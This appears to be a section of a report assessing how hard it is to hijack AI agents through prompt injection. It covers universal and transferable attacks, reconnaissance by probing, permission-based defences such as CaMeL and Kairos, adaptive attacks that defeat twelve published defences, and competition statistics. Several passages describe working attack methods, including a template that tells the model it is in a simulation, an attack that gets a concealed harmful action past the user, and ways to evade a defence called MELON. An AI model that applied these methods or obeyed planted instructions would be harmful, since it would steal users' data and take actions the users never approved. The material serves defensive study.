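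Making a universal attack also does not take much computing time. A TAP run took about 0.6 hours for one task and 2.4 hours for a universal attack, the same time as four single-task runs. GCG took 1.5 and 21.9 hours on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. In two of the settings, GCG worked about as well when it chose replacement tokens at random as when it used the model's weights to guide the choice.

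A stronger attacker model made a much bigger difference. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini to write the injections, the success rate against GPT-5 rose from 2.8% to 4.5% for single-task attacks and from 0.4% to 4.7% for universal ones. Against Qwen3-4B, the success rate of universal attacks rose from 10.7% to 45.2%. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write injections, and occasionally wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. Testing with only GPT-5-mini would have suggested that universal attacks on GPT-5 almost never work.

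*Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a post by the cloud-computing vendor Lambda, offers similar evidence for newer models. In an early trial, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each acted as both attacker and defender. The choice of attacker mattered as much as the choice of defender, and the same styles of persuasion kept succeeding.

### Transfer from one model to another

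An attacker who doesn't know which model he faces, or can't practise on it, needs an attack that transfers, meaning that text developed on one model also works on another. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer with GCG text from Qwen3-4B, using only attacks that had worked at least sometimes on that model.

| Model | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
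| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks kept a good part of their effect on much larger Qwen models but almost none on other companies' models, apart from some on Gemini. Hofer and colleagues conclude that needing access to the target is still a meaningful barrier. But they tested transfer only with GCG's gibberish from a single source model, not with TAP's readable text.

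Attacks written in readable text can transfer much further between models. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition also worked on other models. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the later competition and replayed them on every model in it. They worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B but 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

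The results depended heavily on which model an attack had already beaten. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attackers are therefore better off developing their text on the most resistant model they can access, and practising on a free open model prepares them badly for a commercial one. Entrants could reuse ideas that had worked on other models, which may have raised the transfer rates.

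The same competition produced something close to a universal attack. One template, based on the claim that the model is inside a simulation with special controls, accounted for 63 nearly identical entries that succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. But Dziemian and colleagues looked for such templates only among successful attacks, so the count omits the template's failures. Entrants could also read the full conversation and adjust a few words to suit it.

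These transfer tests targeted only models from 2025, and newer results suggest that old attacks become less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan arena now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. It also reports remarkably low resistance in newer open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Dziemian and colleagues shared attack data with the developers, so some of the improvement in Gemini and Claude may come from training on similar text, and it may not extend to unfamiliar attacks.

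*Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested whether an attacker's skill, rather than a fixed attack text, transfers between models. The researchers trained a language model to attack GPT-5.6-Terra, then used it without further training on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the same family. The attacker succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts. Even within one family, the successful attacks were concentrated in one kind of work. The success rate was 7.9% on tasks involving GitHub, where programmers share code, but 0.7% on shopping and 0.3% on everyday tasks.

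The rest of the agent's software can matter as much as the model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studies attacks that persist in an agent's memory between sessions. When the agent looked up past material in a searchable store, attacks developed on GPT-5-mini worked 80% of the time on that model and 70% of the time on GPT-5. When the agent used a memory tool called Mem0, the success rate fell from 85% on GPT-5-mini to zero on GPT-5. The researchers think Mem0 requires more precisely formatted text, which an attacker would have to work out again for each model.

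### What the attacker can find out

Attackers can easily learn much of what the narrow view assumes they don't know, because many people use the same few products. Anyone can install OpenClaw or subscribe to a commercial assistant, study its tools and default settings, and practise attacks on their own copy.

Chen and colleagues revised their injected text in response to what the agent did, which raised the success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 32.9% with AgentDojo's standard injections to 47.8%. They also fully achieved five of nine goals against Claude Code, though they ran it with MiniMax-M2.1 rather than an Anthropic model. A real attacker should expect a smaller gain from the same number of revisions, because the researchers tested each text on the same user task after every revision. An attacker practicing on his own copy of the agent would have to make up tasks and hope that the victim's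 were similar.

The agent itself can supply many of the missing details. Hofer and colleagues point out that the agent's prompt usually contains the instructions for calling tools and much of the information an attack needs, so the planted text only has to steer the model towards them. They think this partly explains why their universal attacks worked on new tasks. Similarly, when Bargury attacked ChatGPT, he didn't need to know where the victim kept any API keys, because he could have ChatGPT search for them.

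This works best for goals that a stranger can describe in general terms. One AgentDojo goal is to delete the file with ID 13, a number an outsider would have no way of knowing. GPT-5 also tends to ask for details, which is a bigger problem for an attacker who has left them out.

An attacker can sometimes learn the rest by probing. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a post for the security vendor Akamai, describes how someone might do this to Varda, a fictional AI travel agent. By making borderline requests and studying the refusals, the attacker works out that Varda won't book a flight until it sees a successful payment. He then learns the names of its tools and the format of its payment records, and puts a fake record into the conversation. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often probing works, and it illustrates direct injection, since the attacker is a customer typing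 into the chat window. But a company's public chatbot may use the same tools and rules when it reads customers' emails or uploaded documents, so an attacker could learn about them in the chat and then plant his text in an email or document.

A private assistant gives an outsider less to probe. A stranger who emails an employee could learn how her assistant fetches and sends mail by subscribing to the same assistant himself, but he couldn't learn what she will ask it tomorrow or what is in her mailbox. He may not need to know these things. If she asks for a summary of her unread messages every morning, he can use his email to ask the assistant for any password-reset emails without knowing whether she has any.

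## The case that an agent's permissions decide the difficulty

The stranger who asks for password-reset emails gets nothing if the employee's assistant cannot send them to him. Some security researchers and AI companies therefore argue that the difficulty of hijacking an agent depends more on what the agent can read and do than on which model runs it. On this view, the same injected text can be harmless in one system and serious in another. Developers can also change an agent's permissions without waiting for a model that never follows injected instructions.

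### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Even the ability to load an image or offer the user a link can serve as the third, because an attacker can get the tool to put stolen information in the web address, as Bargury did with ChatGPT.

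Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have found such attacks since April 2023. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data left through. These repairs didn't require a model that ignores planted text. He is much more suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

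A vendor can't make this kind of repair for people who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to AI applications, encourages users to combine tools from different sources. Sometimes a single tool provides all the access an attack needs. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues filed by strangers, open private repositories, and publish what it found there in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code.

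Theft is not the only possible harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's idea to cover actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. It advises that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person approving its actions. It can also change configuration mid-session. For example, it could browse the web first and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate.

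OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as a path from a source to a sink. A source is any way for an outsider to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker. Customers will sometimes lie to him, so the company limits the refunds he can give.

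OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT through an email that read like routine office business. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI says filters usually miss such emails because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. ChatGPT therefore has a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. But OpenAI also gives much of the credit to the model's training, which it says causes the model to refuse most of the attacks it knows of before they reach that stage.

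### One email, four assistants

Suppose four employees receive the stranger's email, and each asks her assistant to summarise her unread messages. All four assistants use the same model, so the email is equally likely to reach, be read by and be obeyed by each of them. The table uses the invented odds from the earlier example (90% of emails get past the spam filter, 50% are read, 4% are obeyed, and 10% of bad requests are approved) but leaves out the outgoing-mail check.

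| What the assistant can do | Which condition fails | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise new messages | Capability: it can't send anything | 0 |
| Also search the mailbox | Capability: it can find the reset emails but not send them | 0 |
| Also send mail | None fails by design, so the attacker needs only obedience | 1.8% |
| Search, and send mail with approval | No interruption, whenever the employee refuses | 0.18% |

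If a better-written email made the assistants obey it 40% of the time instead of 4%, the attack's chance of success would rise to 18% for the assistant that sends mail freely and 1.8% for the one that needs approval. It would stay at zero for the assistants that can't send mail.

Those zeros hold only if the summary itself can't send data out. If the mail program loads remote images in the summary, both assistants can leak data, and the one that can search the mailbox can leak far more. The zeros also apply only to this goal. A stranger who can't get the reset emails might instead use the summary to tell the employee to call a fake bank.

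Meta describes a similar attack on an imaginary "Email-Bot" and suggests three ways to stop it. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to sensitive data, or send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Trusting known senders can fail, though, because the attacker's text may arrive in messages from people the victim knows, as it did in the demonstration of self-spreading email that Schneier and colleagues described.

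The LivePI tests only partly support this view. Every group-chat attack worked regardless of which model ran the agent, but models with the same tools differed widely in how often they followed instructions planted in emails, files and web pages. Permissions can make an attack impossible, but when they don't, how often it succeeds still depends heavily on the model.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

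An assistant that can't send mail is safe from this attack but less useful. Ordinary permissions are also coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, injected text can still get the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible email. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to let an agent keep its tools while preventing untrusted text from deciding how the agent uses them.

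Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. CaMeL builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models:

1. A planning model sees the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or an address.
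4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, it checks these records against policies written in code, and allows or refuses the call.

The planning model would turn the employee's request for a summary into a program that fetches her unread messages, summarises them and shows her the result. The program has no step that sends mail, and the stranger's email can't add one because the planning model never receives it.

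This guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and in what order, but not the values it uses in them. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel might trick the reading model into returning the attacker's address, and the message would go there instead. A policy that accepts only recipient addresses from trusted sources would prevent this, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

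CaMeL depends heavily on such policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it with the policies off, injections against the model MiMo-v2.5 succeeded in 138 of 141 cases in one category. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Someone also has to write the policies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a definition of security that doesn't need them. It compares the agent with a reference agent that does the same task without an injection. The agent is secure if an injection never lets an attacker tell apart two values of the user's data that he couldn't already tell apart from the reference agent's behaviour.

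For example, if the user asks her assistant to send a supplier her delivery address, the supplier learns the address even without an attack, so this is not a new leak. If the supplier's injected text also makes the assistant reveal her bank balance, the assistant fails the test, because the supplier can now tell a balance of $500 from one of $5,000, which he couldn't do without the attack.

### What the protection costs

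*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's published AgentDojo results for two 2025 models, which include one successful attack in 1,926 trials. Task completion varied much more. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 62.5% to 81.4% of tasks in each of the four settings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three settings but only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

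*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, tested ten defences on five models. The attacker had six rounds to rewrite each attack text and learned only how often it worked. CaMeL kept attack success to 1.8% or less on every model, but agents using it completed only 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks. The results below are for DeepSeek-v4-Flash across the banking, Slack and travel tasks.

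| Defence | What it does | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.5% | 16.5% |
| PIGuard | Removes text that a classifier flags | 45.6% | 10.5% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to those the request seems to need | 78.9% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls and screens incoming text | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ROPE | Accepts sensitive values only if they trace back to the user | 73.7% | 1.5% |
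| CaMeL | Plans before reading and checks where values came from | 38.6% | 0.5% |

All four defences that restrict actions stopped more attacks than the text filter did, and three of them also let the agent complete more tasks. ROPE seems to offer the best balance between the two, but several of the researchers who tested it also developed it, so an independent test would be useful.

CaMeL fails some tasks for reasons other than its security restrictions. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the other tasks, the program didn't do what the user wanted under either CaMeL or their extension of it, which a better planning model might fix. But both systems blocked another 17 tasks for breaking a policy.

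Other reruns have done worse. An adapted version in *SecureClaw* (2026) stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Part of the variation may come from how well researchers document the tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions leave out the output format, which CaMeL's planning model needs because it has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any. Adding the format is a modest job that developers do once for each environment.

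### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

An agent is harder to protect when the user leaves the choice of action to something the agent will read. In AgentDojo, for example, one request is to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded in 87.5% of such cases, compared with 43.3% when the request specified the action and all its details.

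A planner that hasn't read the list can't know which actions to include. In *The LLMbda Calculus*'s rerun with policies switched off, the planning model worked around this by writing a loop that carried out whatever instructions it found in a file. That made the task possible, but it also let an attacker who could write to the file choose the agent's actions.

Results on more open-ended tasks suggest that AgentDojo can understate how much a restriction reduces an agent's ability to complete its work. Ma and colleagues also used tasks from *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark built around such tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of them without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent.

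Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking have the same problem, because they normally decide each step after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance for all the screens it thought the agent might meet. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed unprotected, the protected version succeeded 28% of the time on the first attempt and completed 57% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

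Attackers couldn't add steps to these programs, but they could influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, so the agent's routine for dismissing such notices clicked it and opened the attacker's site. It is hard to write a policy against this because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen at that point. The researchers also tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model as a check, but neither was reliable.

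Newer designs give up some of CaMeL's certainty to complete more tasks. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent that can act. This design substantially reduced attack success but has no formal guarantee.

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent work freely inside an isolated machine and controls what leaves it. A policy releases or refuses the clear cases. Kairos holds many of the doubtful ones while the agent continues as if they had gone through, and a language model or a person decides on those later, when there is more evidence.

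In one example, a planted guide gets a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits a change to the project. Refusing every hook would break legitimate projects, so Kairos holds this one back. When the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request, and the deciding model then discards the hook.

On AgentDojo, Kairos cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% while completing 85.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the unprotected agent's 82.7%. A strict version that refused every doubtful action was about as secure but completed only 42.7%, so roughly half the completed tasks depend on the deciding model's judgement. That model reads untrusted content, so an attacker can try to fool it too. In tests, Kairos also resisted an attacker who rewrote his text to defeat it. But the measurements assume that a hijacked agent doesn't deliberately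 disguise where its data came from, for example by encoding it.

### When the last barrier is a person

Approval prompts let an agent have all three powers, but they work only if people read them. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, but doesn't estimate how often this happens. If the employee in the example approved nine in ten bad requests instead of one in ten, the attack's chance of success would rise from 0.18% to 1.62%, almost as high as with no approval step.

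How well an approval prompt works probably depends on how often it appears and what it shows. An employee who has to approve every message may soon stop reading them, whereas Safe Url interrupts only rarely and shows the user exactly what data is about to be sent. Some requests are also easier to judge than others. A user is more likely to notice a password-reset email addressed to a stranger than one altered digit in the account number on a bill.

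According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling an agent to do whatever their emails require. But people often want an agent so that they don't have to supervise it. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, which lets Claude Code take many actions without asking first, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Meta concedes that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background.

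### Harm without a forbidden action

Even an assistant that can only summarise can do damage if its user believes it. A stranger's email might make it leave out a real security warning or report a payment deadline that doesn't exist. The harm is in the answer, so there is no tool call to block. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's response as a less serious outcome that its rule doesn't address, and Hempel and colleagues also exclude harm done by the response alone.

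An attacker can also succeed through an action the agent is supposed to take, as the dishonest buyer does in the refund dispute. That is why restricting the agent's tools did little to stop Zhang and colleagues' attacks.

Tracking where information comes from doesn't fully solve this either. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built systems, including CaMeL, failed on the same few cases. In one, the user tells the agent to make a payment based on a document that the attacker has edited. CaMeL's developers place this case outside their threat model, and *The LLMbda Calculus* suggests it is a limit of the whole approach. The software can trace the payment details to the document, but the user has asked the agent to rely on that document. A cap on payments, like the one on refunds in OpenAI's example, would at least limit the loss, although the buyer's extra $175 would probably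 fall below it.

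## Whether repeated and adaptive attempts defeat current models

If an agent's permissions make an attack possible, the attack's success depends on how often the model obeys planted text. The most resistant models obey it in at most a few per cent of attempts, and people disagree about how reassuring that is. An attacker who fails can often try again, so a low success rate protects users only if attempts are few, costly or likely to attract notice.

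### How attempts add up

If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and its k-th power is the chance that all k attempts fail. By this arithmetic, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed against almost any model. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 92% after 500.

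The formula ignores that some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. Suppose attacks on ten user tasks succeed 5% of the time on average. If every task has a 5% chance of being hijacked on each attempt, ten attempts on each should hijack about four of them. If one task has a 50% chance and the other nine are immune, the average is still 5%, but ten attempts on each will almost certainly hijack the vulnerable task and never the others. For a given average, differences between tasks can only reduce the share of tasks that repeated attempts hijack.

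GPT-5 looks more like the second case. Hofer and colleagues' best attack on it succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but it succeeded at least once on 24 of the 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal (30%). Each pair got 24 runs, six for each of the four versions of the attack. If those runs were independent, the attack should have succeeded at least once on 68.5% of the pairs.

This comparison assumes that a pair counts as broken if any of its 24 runs succeeded. Hofer and colleagues define the measure slightly ambiguously, as at least one success within four separate attempts at "optimization and evaluation". But four single runs with a 4.7% success rate could break at most 18.8% of pairs, so the 30% must include repeated runs of the same text.

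The travel tasks explain part of the gap, since the attack never worked on any of those 20 pairs. Without them, the average success rate is 6.3%. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, 79% of the remaining pairs would break, but only 40% did. On the 24 pairs that broke, the attack worked about one time in six. Trying again therefore helps an attacker much more on a weak task than on other tasks.

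The pattern is similar for a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol. At the single-attempt success rates that *Climbing the Hill* reports, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time on GitHub tasks, 7% on shopping tasks and 3% on everyday tasks. These figures may be too high, because tasks within each group probably also vary in how easy they are to attack.

The formula can also understate the danger. It holds p fixed, whereas an attacker who studies his failures can write better text.

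### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested defences on fixed lists of known attacks, which don't adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but these attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

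Four of the 12 defenses dealt with jailbreaking or simple text tasks. The other eight were meant to protect agents from injection, and the team used an automated search to test them on 80 cases from AgentDojo. As in TAP, one model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote candidate texts and another scored how well each one worked. The program stored the most successful texts, keeping a range of lengths and styles, and gave Gemini a selection of past attempts to improve on.

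| Defence | How it works | Attack success after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate model | 71% |
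| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign.

MELON shows how an attacker can exploit a defence's design. This defence runs the agent normally, then runs the model again on what the tools returned, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise that material. If the model makes one of the same tool calls both times, the call probably came from planted text rather than from the user. Some attacks got past this by chance, because they worked only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, it soon learned to write text that told the agent's model to do nothing but summarise if it was already producing a summary.

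These percentages give the share of cases in which a long search eventually found a text that worked, not the success rate per attempt, so the 96% here is not comparable with the 4.7% on GPT-5. Nasr and colleagues say they studied only whether each defence breaks, not how hard it is to break, and they assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. Their search also received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider would seldom see.

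The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. In a selection of cases used to compare people with the automated search, the entrants together broke every case and the search broke 69%. Because this result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, it doesn't mean a typical person would beat the search. But a developer who tests only with automated attacks will probably miss some attacks that people can find.

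In the INFUSE tests, delimiters cut attack success by more than half, but the attack texts were fixed. Nasr and colleagues found that delimiters provided almost no protection against an attacker who revised the text. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, which is reasonable if most attackers don't put in this much work. None of the 12 defences they tested limits what the agent can do, so the results don't count against designs that do, such as CaMeL.

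### How much effort each success took

Gray Swan's public competition shows roughly how many attempts people needed to hijack commercial models. Over three weeks, 464 entrants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models from 2025. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools such as email, 15 involved agents that write code, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

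In nearly every scenario, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave a final reply that didn't reveal it. For example, an entrant might try to make an assistant mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model judged the reply. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to see only the final reply, and an agent's full record of actions is usually too long for them to check.

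The entrants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31. Every model sometimes failed, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 138 for an even chance of beating Claude Opus 4.5 and 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a big practical difference for anyone who can't automate the work.

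The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Entrants in the competition could try a text, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit the text for judging. They submitted 67,634 texts, of which 12.8% succeeded. A rate based on every text they tried would also be correct, but it could give a very different impression.

Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model. If entrants had been exhausting a small set of weaknesses, their success rate should have fallen during the competition, and it didn't. But the count excluded only exact duplicates, so an entrant could score again by slightly rewording a working attack. Entrants could also switch models or scenarios freely, and a few skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the results. The rate was steady across a changing group of entrants, but one person attacking one task might well have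 stalled.

The organisers also turned off extended reasoning on ten of the models, including Opus 4.5, to make the comparison fairer to models without it. The rates for those ten might be different with reasoning turned on.

### Automated attackers, and training on what they find

Competitions are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated attackers. One is Shade, which Gray Swan trained to find attacks and developers have used to test frontier models, according to Dziemian and colleagues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that outside firms ran several tests on Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, before its release. These included a public bounty for successful injections, a test based on Gray Swan's arena, and Shade. Gray Swan's rules for where injected text may go keep such tests plausible, but they also help the attacker by excluding short fields.

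Developers can also retrain a model on the attacks that succeed. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that using a tool that finds more of these attacks doesn't always produce a safer model. The paper compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each is a language model that gradually learns to write successful attacks by receiving a reward whenever its text hijacks the target.

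The researchers ran both attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against two small open models. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks on Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer broke 33%. PISmith collected 7,132 working attack texts, compared with 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised training taught the model to copy the actions it took when no attack was present, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted.

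They tested the retrained models on 40 different tasks with three kinds of attack that neither collection contained. One used prewritten text, and the other two were automated searches with about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the number of tasks broken by whichever attack did best.

| Model and method of retraining | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
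| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but the difference was only one or two tasks in all but the first. On Llama, PISmith had collected only 7% more texts than RL-Hammer, so the two Llama comparisons hardly test the effect of quantity. The evidence that more attacks can make training less effective comes mostly from one small model.

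He and colleagues think PISmith kept reusing a few tricks. Once an attacker learns that claiming the user's task is already finished works, it can earn rewards by repeating that claim across tasks. Both tools have measures to encourage variety, but these compare wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful text redirected the agent, then used statistics to reduce the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from other sources. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, reached about 0.60. It adds an extra reward for successful texts that the existing list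 explains poorly.

PIPETTE's collection of attacks produced the most robust model in all four set-ups, with 1 to 8 of the 40 tasks broken. It was also the largest of the three collections, so size does no harm if the attacks are varied. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from size.

The full system also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the more effective search broke 37 of the 40 tasks before this training and 4 after it. On the newer Qwen3.6-27B, it broke 28 before and 2 after. Qwen completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks after the training, down from 93.8%. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The rates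 before training are therefore higher than they would be on typical tasks.

A stronger attacker might also undo much of the improvement. The searches used a small attacking model (4 billion parameters) with no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. Under the same searches, Meta SecAlign let through at most 12.5% of attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues broke it in 96% of their cases using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two teams used different tasks and possibly different model sizes. The undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama was also hard to hijack, possibly because it is bad at using tools. But a gap that large is a good reason to wait for tougher tests before trusting PIPETTE's numbers.

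### What a real attacker can see and retry

The researchers' attackers could all learn from their failures, which someone writing to a stranger's assistant normally can't do.

| Attacker | Attempts on the same task | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues' search | Many | The agent's output, a score and sometimes a filter's confidence |
| Nasr and colleagues' competitors | Many | The agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happen |
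| Gray Swan's competitors | Many | The agent's response |
| PIPETTE's searches | Up to 250 | A record of the agent's actions |
| A stranger emailing an employee | About one a day | Usually nothing |

If the stranger's email fails, he doesn't know whether the spam filter caught it, the assistant ignored it or the employee was on holiday. If the employee asks for one summary each morning, 250 attempts would take over eight months. He could send several emails before one summary, but the assistant would read them together, and several strange requests might be easier to recognise than one.

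An attacker can avoid most of these problems by practising elsewhere. *Agent Hacks Agents* comes close to testing this. An automated attacker practised on one set of tasks and recorded its explanation for each successful attack. It then got a single attempt at each of 56 new tasks, with no feedback. The targets were Claude Code and Codex, each running three open-weight models from 2026 instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's own.

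The single attempts succeeded 25.0% of the time on average in Claude Code and 20.2% in Codex. Attacks published with the benchmark, which involved no practice, succeeded 10.7% of the time in Claude Code and 5.4% in Codex. The practice took between 28 and 100 runs for each combination of agent and model, so almost anyone could afford it. Within Codex, success rates ranged from 8.9% with Kimi-K2.6 to 41.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

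The attacker had several advantages that the stranger lacks. It knew which model it faced and could see the context of each task, and the new tasks came from the same benchmark as the practice ones. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker who can practice on something similar doesn't need to retry against the victim. How much the practice helps depends on what the attacker learns from it. When the researchers removed a component that regularly reviewed the attacker's explanations, its success rate in practice barely changed (74.0% to 72.5%), but its success rate on new tasks fell by 17.8 percentage points. As with PISmith, a high success rate in practice did not reliably predict how useful the attacks would be elsewhere.

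An attacker can also spread his attempts over many people, which helps a lot if he will take anyone's password but not if he wants one particular person's email. In the earlier example, one email to each of 1,000 employees succeeded nine times on average. The outcomes would not be independent, because people who use the same assistant share its weaknesses. He might get no successes or dozens, but the average would still be nine.

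The remaining protection is that failed attempts may give the attacker away. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure has a probability d of alerting someone who then shuts him out. His chance of ever succeeding, however patient he is, is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt and no risk of discovery will succeed eventually. If 5% of his failed attempts get him caught and stopped, his chance of ever succeeding falls to 17%, and if 20% do, it falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a developer can make a model with a 1% failure rate much safer by detecting and acting on failed attacks. This works less well against an attacker who practises on his own copy of the model. The developer of a commercial assistant might notice unusual activity in his account, but nobody else is monitoring an open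 model that he runs on his own computer.

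## How the feasibility of an attack is rated

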